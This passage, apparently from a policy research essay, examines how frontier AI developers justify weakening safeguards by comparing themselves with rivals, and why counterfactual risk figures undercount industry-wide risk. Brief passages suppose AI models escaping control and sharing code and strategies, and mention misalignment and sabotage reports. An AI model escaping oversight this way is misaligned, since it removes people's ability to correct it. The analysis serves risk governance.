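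OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should learn if it uses its clause. The same reasoning would be much harder to detect at Meta, Microsoft or Amazon, where the comparison is part of deciding how dangerous a model is. A company that concludes its model adds little to existing tools doesn't adopt the stricter safeguard, so it has no need to lower it later.

### Whether total risk would stay the same

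According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to justify lowering its safeguards has to establish that a rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. None of the policies they examined explains how the company would do this.

Companies find the first step difficult even with their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that its AI progress had accelerated by less than the factor of 2 that its threshold requires. According to Zinner, METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold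 by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A company assessing a rival has far less information and may have to rely on the rival's own publicity.

The second step, comparing safeguards, is no easier, because developers keep some of them secret and different methods can work equally well. A company might conclude that a rival has no protection against a certain kind of misuse when the rival has not described it publicly. Secrecy can also make a rival look safer than it is. Google, for example, looked safer than it was before break-ins to its models became public. But a company that wants to save money on safeguards has a motive to underestimate its rival's.

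For the third step, Williams and colleagues distinguish between misuse, accidents and loss of control. They list three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same when one of two equally capable models already has weak safeguards.

The first condition is that criminals and terrorists know the rival's model can help them. Someone who has only heard of ChatGPT may never try a more obscure model, so weaker safeguards on ChatGPT would give that person help they would not otherwise get. Williams and colleagues rate this condition as questionable.

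Switching to a competitor's model must also be easy. Moving between chatbots is usually easy, but running an open-weight model may require expensive hardware and some technical skill. An attacker who already uses one company's model might give up rather than set up another, so this condition is questionable too.

Finally, the two models must not be complementary, meaning that an attacker gains nothing by using both. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold. One model might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the software for it, so the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

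All three conditions are easiest to meet when the rival's model is famous, easy to run and at least as good as the developer's at every dangerous task. A leading open-weight model could come close to this for some kinds of misuse, which would make the argument for relaxing a safeguard fairly strong. But open-weight models are generally months behind the frontier, so a developer could rarely use them to justify weaker safeguards on its newest model.

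Accidents are different because their victims do not seek out the most dangerous model. Suppose a chatbot fault seriously harms one user in a million each year, and a rival with 50 million users has not fixed it, so about 50 of them are harmed. If a company with 100 million users stops protecting them against the same fault, about 100 more people will be harmed. The rival's failure to fix the fault does not reduce that number, because the company's users would not have switched to the rival if the company had kept its safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite bad health advice and "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot worsens a user's mental health, as examples of such risks.

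The third step also fails for loss of control, for a similar reason. If two carelessly guarded models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. Several escaped models could be worse than one, because they might exchange code and strategies. A company that lowers its safeguards against loss of control therefore adds a second source of risk alongside the rival's model. It could claim to add almost no risk only if the rival's model was already nearly certain to cause the same catastrophe.

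Comparing a product's safety with that of existing products can be reasonable. European transport regulators, for example, use a principle that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The AI clauses differ because they can let a company lower its safety standard toward that of a less careful competitor. Williams and colleagues observe that it's hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline weaken its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers. They also warn that if one company weakens its safeguards, others could follow, and that small increases in risk could add up across the industry even if each company measured its own correctly.

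### Whether the old promises distorted risk assessment

Karnofsky defended version 3.0 on the day Anthropic released it. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and took significant responsibility for the change. His main argument was that the old commitments gave Anthropic a reason to misjudge its own models. If Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have needed protection against state-backed attackers, and he did not think it could build that in time without pausing or slowing down drastically. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models were less capable, or the safeguards closer to ready, than they were. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make an unreasonable decision.

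Karnofsky also thought that impossible targets motivate people poorly. Anthropic's promise to resist "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, had worked because the goal was hard but achievable. The promise led many departments to cooperate on filters that might otherwise have had low priority. But the higher security levels were so demanding that staff could only gamble on unlikely solutions or make small improvements and hope for more time. He did not expect a pause by Anthropic to persuade others in the political climate of early 2026.

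An assessment from two weeks before the rewrite supports his concern. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the most immediate risks of misalignment. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, but admitted that ruling this threshold out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". The decision may well have been right, but a company's interests could most easily sway its judgment under these conditions.

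Anthropic could have removed the pressure by reducing the consequences of crossing a threshold or by letting someone else decide whether it had crossed one, and Karnofsky's argument is consistent with either approach. Version 3.0 mostly reduces the consequences. The company must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to assess the risk, although since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review.

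Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Anthropic has the same incentive under version 3.0 whenever it believes the industry's absolute risk is high and wants to continue. The duty to disclose absolute risk makes a bad argument easier to spot, but Anthropic still writes the comparison.

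Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the research threshold is some evidence for Karnofsky's view, because the old policy could have forced the company to stop after reaching that conclusion and the new one did not. But Anthropic made the announcement in an amendment to its prospectus, where companies have to warn investors about serious risks, so securities law may explain its candour better than the new policy does. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Outsiders cannot check the decision because the forecasts behind it are not fully public.

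Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying it. They worried that, without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Some people had also lost trust in Anthropic because it had let its commitment look firmer than it was, which Karnofsky acknowledged as a failure. But Williams and Freund had never thought a pause was likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the risk reports, which cover some internal models and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed.

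Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but it justifies dropping only the promises that Anthropic could not have kept. Williams and Freund suggest several it could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain capability. They add that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since by its own account only rules for everyone would solve the problem. Amodei's November essay partly answers that criticism by proposing federal legislation with risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development.

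### What regulators allow

No regulator has clearly endorsed competitors' models as a general baseline for risk. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose AI can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, treats security separately from other safety measures. Williams and colleagues think the code lets a company compare its model with open-weight models when deciding how well to protect it from theft. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download.

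They found it less clear whether a company may use the same comparison to weaken safeguards against misuse or loss of control. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the code, so they are unlikely to have misread it through carelessness. Until the European Commission or a court settles the question, a company takes a legal risk if it lowers these safeguards because a rival did.

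SB 53, California's frontier AI law, lets large developers set the thresholds in their own safety policies. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers cases in which a model would "materially contribute" to a disaster, a test similar to the one English judges used in asbestos cases. The definition excludes information that is already public, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (the kind of general-purpose model that underlies chatbots). A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion merely because a competitor's chatbot would have given the same answer.

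Claims for damages could also discourage these clauses. Williams and colleagues note that a company that identifies a danger, adopts a safeguard and later weakens it to match a competitor will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Its own safety policy would be evidence that it foresaw the harm. If several companies' models contributed to one injury, some courts might hold each company liable, as American courts do with the people responsible for two fires that merge.

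## How separate discounts add up to more than a shared limit

A regulator cannot calculate the total risk the industry creates by adding up developers' counterfactual contributions, even if every developer measures its own perfectly. The campsite warden made this mistake when he added four campers' reports of 0.1% and let all four fires burn. The invented figures below show how a regulator could make the same mistake with AI developers.

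### Five developers under a 1% limit

Suppose governments agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe must stay below 1% a year. Five developers each have a gross risk of 0.5% a year, and these risks are independent. The chance that all five get through the year without a catastrophe is 0.995⁵, or 97.52%. The total risk is therefore 2.48%, about two and a half times the limit.

Each developer now applies the replaceability discount. Because rivals really would take on 90% of its risk if it left, it records a contribution of 0.05%. The five recorded contributions add up to 0.25%, so the industry seems to be using only a quarter of its 1% limit. Fifteen more developers of the same kind could join before the recorded total reached 1%, but the true total would then be 9.5%.

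If every developer discounts its risk by a substitution rate *s*, a limit of *L* on their total recorded risk allows total gross risk of up to *L*/(1 − *s*). The 1% limit therefore allows 10% at a substitution rate of 90% and 20% at 95%. Under perfect substitution, it allows any amount. The substitution rate probably rises as more developers enter, because a departing company's customers have more places to go. Each developer's recorded risk would then shrink as the total gross risk grew.

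The "better us" version of the argument loosens the limit further. If a developer's replacement would be 1.2 times as risky, the developer records −0.04%, because rivals would add 108% of its risk if it stayed out. Its entry then seems to free most of the room under the limit that another developer needs.

Nobody runs a scheme like this yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that frontier developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators limit the probability of harm. But companies can make the same mistake without a formal sum if each one goes ahead whenever its own contribution to the risk is small, because nothing limits how many small contributions there are.

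### Why accurate records give the wrong total

Each developer in the example compares a world with five developers to a world with four. To find the risk they create together, we have to compare five developers with none. Let *R*(*n*) be the total risk when *n* developers are active. Each developer records *R*(5) − *R*(4), while the risk that would disappear if they all abstained is:

**R(5) − R(0) = [R(5) − R(4)] + [R(4) − R(3)] + [R(3) − R(2)] + [R(2) − R(1)] + [R(1) − R(0)]**

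Only the first bracket appears in anyone's records, and the others can be much larger. The table shows what happens if the developers leave one at a time and the remaining developers take on 90% of each departing developer's risk, split equally. The table adds the risks for simplicity, so the total starts at 2.5% instead of 2.48%.

| Developers active | Risk each carries | Fall in total risk when one leaves | Total risk afterwards |
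|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50% | 0.05 points | 2.45% |
| 4 | 0.61% | 0.06 points | 2.39% |
| 3 | 0.80% | 0.08 points | 2.31% |
| 2 | 1.15% | 0.12 points | 2.19% |
| 1 | 2.19% | 2.19 points | 0% |

Almost all of the fall comes when the last developer leaves, because nobody remains to replace it. Each developer's discount is calculated as if the other four stay, so the discounts can't be used to work out what would happen if all five stopped. The rule is also stricter for a monopoly than for a crowded industry. A lone developer with a risk of 2.19% would have to record all of it and would break the limit, but five developers with a higher total risk pass easily.

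Better auditing would not solve this, since every record is already correct.

The records would be accurate for the group as a whole if its replacements all came from outside it. Suppose companies in countries that never accepted the limit would create 90% of the risk even if all five developers stopped. The five would then add only 0.25 percentage points together. But the world would still face a 2.25% risk without them, so the limit would have failed for a different reason. A shared limit works only if it covers the companies most likely to step in.

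People who evaluate charities have met the same problem when assigning credit for good outcomes. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently. Each would have invented it without the other, so each made a counterfactual contribution of zero, and neither gets credit for calculus.

The sum can also be too high. In another of Sempere's examples, two donors each pay half the cost of a project that produces 15 units of benefit. The project needs both donations, so each donor can claim all 15 units, and their claims add up to 30. An AI equivalent would be an attack that requires both of two companies' models. If the attack has a 2% chance of happening, each company records a contribution of 2%, and the records sum to 4%. Because the sum can be too low or too high, a regulator cannot correct it by multiplying it by a fixed number.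 Sempere prefers a rule for dividing up an outcome under which the shares always add up to the total.

### Five unguarded models

The gap between recorded and actual risk is widest under overdetermination, when any one of several models would be enough to cause the harm. Suppose five companies each have an unguarded model that could give an attacker everything needed for a catastrophe, and the chance of such an attack is 2% a year. The risk would be the same if only one of these models existed, because the attacker needs only one. If a single company added safeguards, the attacker would use another company's model and the risk would stay at 2%. Each company therefore accurately records a contribution of zero, and the recorded total is zero even though the actual risk is twice the limit.

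In the earlier example, rivals had to expand to replace a developer that left, but here they do not have to do anything because their models are already available. The companies are in the same position as Parfit's two gunmen, and any number of others could join them without adding to the recorded risk.

Williams and colleagues describe a variation in which a worker spends his career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma. He would still fall ill if one, two or three of the mines introduced protection, and would avoid the disease only if a fourth did too. Someone who studied the mines one at a time would conclude that protection was useless at all of them.

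When the risks are large, the amounts that developers record can add up to far less than the total risk, even if no model is an exact substitute for another. A comment on *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, describes a hypothetical case in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone. The first to succeed determines what happens, and there is only a 10% chance that it has made its system safe enough. The chance of disaster is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so each developer could record the difference of 2.88 percentage points. Their records would add up to 8.64 percentage points.

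The commenter was correcting a claim in *marginal risk is bs* that, with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total risk. The post's author accepted the correction and added a footnote about overdetermination. But the correction makes marginal risk look like a worse guide to total risk, because it shows that each developer's marginal risk can be tiny even when disaster is almost certain.

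According to the same footnote, developers use similar technology, so their risks are unlikely to be independent. If a catastrophe in the five-developer example could come only from a hidden flaw shared by all their models, the models would fail together or not at all, and the total risk would be 0.5%, which is within the limit. A real industry's total risk would lie somewhere between the extremes, and the break-ins of summer 2026 suggest that different companies' models fail in similar ways.

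Adding up gross risks would give 2.5% in either case, which is too high if the risks overlap. But as long as every catastrophe involves at least one of the developers, the sum of accurate gross risks is never lower than the total risk, while the sum of counterfactual contributions can be.

### Expecting competitors to be reckless

So far the developers have compared themselves with rivals that are already active, but a company might also count the systems it expects its rivals to release. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warned in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it reasons that "its competitors will behave recklessly".

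This could happen with the unguarded models. Suppose all five companies currently guard their models and none may add more than 1% to the total risk. A company that expects its rivals to keep their safeguards will find that removing its own would add 2%, so it keeps them. If it expects even one rival to remove its safeguards, it will find that removing its own adds nothing. When two companies each expect the other to remove its safeguards, both remove theirs, and both predictions come true.

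The same rule and models can therefore lead every company to be careful or none to be, depending on what the companies expect. Each careless company could later show that its forecast was accurate, but it would be harder to establish that the forecast had helped cause the result.

Koessler and colleagues raised this as a possibility and gave no example of a company that had reasoned this way. But Anthropic's 2024 clause made such reasoning possible, because it applied even when a rival was only about to cross a capability threshold. A rule that counted only models already on the market would remove this danger, but it would still give each of the five unguarded models a contribution of zero.

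### A baseline that rises with every release

Comparing each new model with competitors' models can also let risk build up over time. Suppose a new model may be at most 0.1 percentage points riskier than the riskiest model already available, which starts at 0.25% a year. If each release uses the full allowance, the first raises the highest risk to 0.35%, which becomes the baseline for the second. The eighth release takes it past 1%, and the twelfth takes it to 1.45%, 1.2 points above the starting level, even though every release met the rule.

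If five developers took turns, each would need to release only two or three models for this to happen. At the pace of flagship launches in April 2026, all twelve releases would take about a month.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, calls this "risk creep". Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes how several models could each add too little risk to cross a threshold, but together compound into a large increase. The report adds that an irresponsible company could release a risky model and shift the baseline for everyone. In the example, one model that broke the rule by adding a full point would let every other developer add slightly more than a point without breaking it.

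It is notable that this warning comes from the industry's own organisation, several of whose members use moving baselines.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe the problem as a choice between two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They warn that under a post-AI baseline, each model may look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. A reader who sees that a model adds "little" risk may therefore not know whether it is being compared with the technology of 2023 or with last month's models.

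If the rule allows a percentage increase instead of a fixed number of points, the risk grows faster. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as a baseline could lead to exponential growth in the total risk. If each model is 10% riskier than the last, the risk roughly triples after twelve releases and is almost ten times as high after twenty-four. The paper objects especially to judging an open-weight model by its developer's previous open-weight release. Being strict here is sensible because nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a baseline that includes one is unlikely to come back down.

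Lowering the amount of risk each release may add does not help much. As *marginal risk is bs* points out, a developer can add risk at the same pace by taking smaller increments more often. If the rule allowed only 0.05 points per release, a company could release twice as many models and add the same total. A limit on how much each company may add in a year would prevent this, but the combined total would still depend on the number of companies. If ten companies each add one point a month, together they add about ten points a month.

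The European transport rule avoids this drift because it requires each new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. It does not cap total risk, however, since ten equally safe railways will have more accidents than one.

Ziosi and colleagues list the build-up of risk across developers as an open problem. They classify it as a shortcoming in how companies apply risk management rather than a lack of scientific agreement. That seems right for the build-up itself, which can be shown with simple addition, but it is harder to agree on a baseline that every developer would accept.

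### When the figures can be added

The developers' separate figures add up to nearly the right total when the risks are small, independent and not replaced by rivals. If one of the five developers left and its rivals took on none of its risk, the total would fall from 2.48% to 1.99%. Each developer would record that difference, 0.49%, and the five figures would sum to 2.45%, close to the 2.48% total.

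American regulators of rocket launches have relied on this kind of addition. According to Koessler and colleagues, they used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and the blast wave. They later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the old total of 90. The regulators could add the limits because nobody discounted the danger from debris on the grounds that a blast might have killed the same people.

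A baseline fixed at a date prevents drift, because a company cannot use the previous release to justify the next one. In the twelve-release example, if the baseline stayed at 0.25%, the second model would be 0.2 points above it and would fail. A fixed baseline also stops any company from excusing its unguarded model by pointing to the other four. Compared with a world before any of them existed, each adds 2%, which breaks the 1% limit. The five figures sum to 10%, which far overstates the combined risk, but the error is on the side of caution.

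Someone still has to add up the figures. If a regulator checked five models one by one, and each was 0.5 points above a 2023 baseline, all five would pass a 1% test even though their increases total 2.5 points.

A baseline is harder to set for some risks than for others. Koessler and colleagues distinguish risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from risks that it creates, such as an AI system escaping human control. Without AI, the second kind of risk is zero, so a developer's marginal risk over a world without AI equals its gross risk. For cyberattacks, someone has to estimate how much damage criminals would have done without AI.

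In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cybercrime. They split cybercrime into several kinds of attack. For each kind, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. California's frontier AI law treats $1 billion of damage as catastrophic, which is 0.2% of the central estimate. Nobody could detect an increase that small in the total, so the result depends on the estimates for each kind of attack, and Anterola and colleagues describe their values as illustrative.

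They also found that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks specifies a comparison with a world "without generative AI", while OpenAI's two thresholds specify none. They propose a common minimum standard and a shared way of measuring it, so that outsiders can compare companies. Such a standard would make the figures easier to add, but it would apply to each company separately and so would not cap their total.

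The Frontier Model Forum gives two main objections to fixed baselines. One is that they could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is the replaceability argument again, and it supports applying the same baseline to every developer. The other is that the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If scientists published a dangerous method in 2025, a model that repeated it would look more dangerous against a 2023 baseline than it was.

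A regulator could meet the second objection by updating the baseline for everything except AI, much as California's law does for public information.

A fixed baseline also has to apply to the whole decision. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic was using a fixed 2023 baseline in mid-2025 to assess a model's danger before safeguards, but its 2024 clause still allowed it to weaken the safeguards because of a rival.

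## Charging developers for all their risk or only for the difference they make

A shared risk limit needs a rule for how much of it each developer uses up. A regulator, or a group of developers policing themselves, could count each developer's gross risk against the limit, or the risk it added when it arrived, an equal share of the total, or its counterfactual contribution. The table applies these rules to the two earlier examples, both with a limit of 1% a year. In one, five similar developers each have a gross risk of 0.5%, and rivals would take on 90% of that risk if one left. In the other, any one of five unguarded models would be enough for an attack that has a 2% chance of happening.

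| Rule | Five similar developers | Sum | Five unguarded models | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross risk | 0.5% each | 2.5% | 2% each | 10% |
| Order of entry | 2.19%, then 0.12%, 0.08%, 0.06% and 0.05% | 2.5% | 2% for the first, 0% for the rest | 2% |
| Equal split | 0.5% each | 2.5% | 0.4% each | 2% |
| Counterfactual contribution | 0.05% each | 0.25% | 0% each | 0% |
| Actual total | | 2.48% | | 2% |

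### Gross charging

Under gross charging, two of the five similar developers fill the limit, and the regulator has to turn the other three away unless all five cut their risk to 0.2% each. In the earlier example, the remaining developers expanded whenever one left. An enforced limit would prevent this, because they would be charged for the extra risk. The substitution rate therefore depends partly on the rules. A developer that discounts its risk by 90% because its rivals would expand is assuming that nobody enforces the limit on those rivals.

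Counting the unguarded models' shared risk five times makes no difference when that risk is 2%, since each model exceeds the limit by itself. But if the chance of an attack were 0.4%, the five charges would add up to 2% and exceed the limit, although the actual risk was well below it. A regulator could avoid this by estimating the risk of such an attack for all the models together and counting it once.

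The rule requires an estimate of each developer's risk after its safeguards have taken effect, which Ziosi and colleagues call residual risk. British regulators, for example, consider a nuclear plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Koessler and colleagues, who cite this limit, warn that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and that a limit could tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. If each of the similar developers reported half its true risk, four would fit under the limit, and the actual total would be about 2%.

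American air pollution law offers one way to deal with this. Where the air is cleaner than national standards require, the Clean Air Act lets pollution rise by only a fixed amount. When officials count a new factory against that amount, they generally presume it will emit as much as its permit allows, but the owner can present evidence that it emits less. An AI regulator could charge each developer at the top of the credible range until the developer provides better evidence. Developers would then have a reason to measure their risk properly, although they could still try to hide evidence that the range should be higher.

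Gross charging rewards developers for making their own systems safer. It gives them no credit for publishing a safety method that makes rivals' systems safer, and it provides no way to choose which two of the five similar developers may operate. Under the Clean Air Act, officials mostly allocate the permitted increase in pollution to applicants in the order they apply, but they can hold some back for later applicants.

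### Order of entry

A regulator could instead charge each developer for how much its arrival raised total risk. The charges add up to the total, but they are very uneven. The first company to release an unguarded model pays for the whole 2%, and a company that releases an equally dangerous one a week later pays nothing. Among the similar developers, the first pays for 2.19% because it would initially serve the whole market.

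If the regulator enforces the limit from the beginning, it refuses the first unguarded model and then assesses the next applicant as the first. The rule works much less well once dangerous models are already on the market. If officials treat those models as the starting point, they charge every later one nothing. If the first company then withdraws, they must either move its 2% charge to a company they had told owed nothing, or leave the risk uncounted.

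To apply this rule, the regulator has to know who came first and how much each release raised the total risk. Companies could dispute what counts as a release, or hold back a finished model until a rival has paid for the new risk. The rule usefully discourages companies from being the first to create a new danger, but it gives followers no reason to add safeguards.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses similar reasoning to set how much scrutiny a release should get. It recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well below them. This is a sensible way to ration auditors' time, but it would be an unsafe way to count risk. The framework warns that comparing a model with a baseline at release does not establish how much harm the model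 could cause later.

### Equal shares and the Shapley value

Under the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, a developer's charge is how much it raises the total risk when the developers arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

With five unguarded models, each company arrives first in a fifth of the possible orders of arrival. It adds 2% to the risk in those orders and nothing in the rest, so its average is 0.4%. This is the same as an equal split because the companies are interchangeable. If one company adds safeguards, its charge falls to zero and the other four are each charged 0.5%. The total risk has not changed, but the company has a reason to add safeguards that counterfactual charging would not give it.

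Banks face a related problem when they divide a portfolio's risk among their trading desks. The total is usually smaller than the sum of the desks' separate risks, because one desk's gains can offset another's losses. In *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025) compared the main ways of dividing the total and concluded that the Shapley value was the best compromise between simplicity, mathematical properties, accuracy and computing time. An exact calculation takes exponentially longer as the number of desks grows, but randomly sampling the orders in which desks are added makes an estimate manageable even for dozens of desks.

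In AI, the obstacle would be estimating the risk from each group of developers, not the time needed to compute the result. Five developers can form only 32 groups, counting the empty one, but unless they are interchangeable, each group needs its own estimate, including for worlds in which only one of them exists. A bank can use its own records to recalculate its losses without a given trading desk, but nobody has records of an AI industry without OpenAI.

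Equal shares also shrink as more companies release unguarded models. With twenty such models instead of five, each company's share would be 0.1%, so a rule that allowed any developer with a share below 0.5% would permit all of them. A company could reduce its own share by helping others to release similar models. The regulator therefore has to compare the limit with the total risk rather than with each share.

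Work on computer agents suggests that no simple formula will both add up to the total blame and reward good behaviour. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, studied how to divide blame when cooperating agents do worse than they could have. Blaming each agent for the improvement it could have made alone, with the others unchanged, never penalises an agent for doing better. But it can assign very little blame when the agents needed to change together, as the companies with unguarded models do. The Shapley value assigns the right total, but it can give an agent more blame after a change that improved the group's result. The researchers designed another method to avoid penalising improvement and overblaming agents, but it leaves some blame unassigned. Rival companies are not cooperating agents, so this is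 an analogy, but the same trade-off appears in both of our examples.

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide the risk of an extreme event among agents' actions. An action gets a zero share only if it makes no difference in any context. None of the five unguarded models would get a zero share, since each would add 2% if the other four did not exist.

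### The case for counterfactual charging

Charging developers only for the difference they make still requires the difficult estimate of gross risk. A developer needs that figure, along with the other quantities in the earlier formula, to calculate its contribution.

Williams and colleagues note that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. Researchers can compare what novices can do with a model and with a search engine, for example, without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. But marginal risk is not easier to measure when that requires forecasting how an industry would have developed without one of its largest companies.

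A developer could lower its charge by choosing a convenient rival for the comparison or exaggerating how close that rival is. It could also lower its charge by making itself easier to replace. If one of the similar developers shared its technology with competitors, and this raised its substitution rate from 90% to 95%, its charge would halve to 0.025%, even if its own risk stayed the same and its competitors became more dangerous.

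The best argument for counterfactual charging is that gross charging can keep out a careful newcomer. Suppose two developers with a gross risk of 0.5% each have filled the 1% limit. A safer company with a gross risk of 0.3% wants to enter. It would win most of one incumbent's customers, cutting that incumbent's risk to 0.1%. The total would fall from 1% to 0.9%, but gross charging would still exclude the newcomer because the limit is already full. Under counterfactual charging, the newcomer would count as −0.1% and could enter.

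This is a serious objection, because a safety rule should not protect dangerous companies from safer competitors. But a regulator can solve the problem without discounting the newcomer's risk. It can enter the full 0.3% and let the newcomer claim the benefit as a separate credit once it is proven. When the incumbent's measured risk falls to 0.1%, the regulator lowers the incumbent's entry. It does not have to establish why the risk fell, since the limit depends only on the total.

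However, the newcomer needs room before it can displace anyone, and total risk could reach 1.3% in the meantime. The regulator could keep 0.3 points in reserve for such cases, as officials may do under the Clean Air Act, or make the newcomer buy room from an incumbent. But a reserve would leave incumbents less room, and they might refuse to sell to a competitor that threatens their business.

Credits are harder to check when the limit doesn't cover the displaced company, perhaps because its country has not joined. The regulator then has no entry for that company to lower, and the newcomer has to prove that the company would have built something it now won't build. Carbon markets have issued credits for claims of this kind for about two decades.

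### What happened to carbon offsets

A country's greenhouse gas inventory records what its power stations, vehicles and farms emit. The country can subtract carbon that its forests absorbed, but not emissions that factories elsewhere would have caused if its own had closed. An offset credit, by contrast, represents a tonne of carbon dioxide that a project claims to have removed or prevented, measured against a baseline estimate of what would have happened without the project. The buyer uses the credit to cancel a tonne of its own emissions, so total emissions rise if the baseline was too high.

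West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, tested such baselines for projects that sold credits for preventing deforestation in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. For each site, they combined unprotected areas into a comparison with similar characteristics and a similar rate of forest loss before the project started. They used later deforestation in those areas to estimate how much forest the site would have lost without the project.

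The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that only eight of the 26 projects showed any evidence of reducing deforestation, and none reduced it by as much as claimed. Eighteen projects had published enough data for the researchers to check their credits. CIFOR, a forestry research centre, reports that these 18 were expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, of which about 5.4 million (6.1%) probably represented real reductions.

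*Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023), a rebuttal, disputes these results. Later studies have been somewhat more favorable to the projects but have also found large overclaims. Tang et al., in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, examined 52 projects in 12 countries and found greater benefits than earlier studies had, but fewer than 20% of the projects met their targets. Asianet Newsable reports their totals as 228 million credits and 35 million real reductions.

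The problem extends well beyond forests. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, including only studies that used experiments or a credible comparison. The projects and methods these studies covered accounted for 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued, and 812 million of those 972 million probably did not represent real reductions.

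| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial waste gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction |
| Improved forest management in the United States | No significant reduction |

The best results came from HFC-23, where the baseline was clearest because factories rarely have a business reason to destroy the gas unless they are paid to. Even there, payment changed the baseline. Some plants produced more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it, and two produced less when they could not claim credits. An AI developer could similarly announce a reckless release and then ask for credit for cancelling it.

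Participants can overclaim without being dishonest. The American forest projects often used the regional average as the baseline, but the owners who joined had already been cutting fewer trees than average for decades, so they could earn credits without changing anything. AI developers could do the same if a regulator compared them with an industry average, since those already safer than average would be the most eager to join.

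West and colleagues thought some developers of tropical forest projects had also relied on outdated trends, and others might have inflated their baselines to sell more credits. According to West et al. (2025), companies in the market have been slow or reluctant to fix the methods.

Independent experts struggle with these estimates too. Probst and colleagues compared two research groups' results for the same 26 forest projects. One group's estimates implied that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other's that 18.5% were, and their figures for individual projects correlated at only 0.4. Both groups could compare forests with similar land nearby, but there are too few frontier developers for such a comparison.

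A carbon-offset project can do some good even if its credits are exaggerated. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* describes a 2026 analysis of six evaluations covering 44 projects. The analysis found that the projects had issued almost eleven times too many credits, but that four in five had protected forest. A safety-focused AI company could likewise do some good while greatly overestimating it. If the newcomer in our example claimed to displace 0.4 points of risk but had exaggerated elevenfold, it would displace only about 0.04. With a gross risk of 0.3%, it would raise total risk by about 0.26 points instead of lowering it by 0.1.

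### Keeping two ledgers

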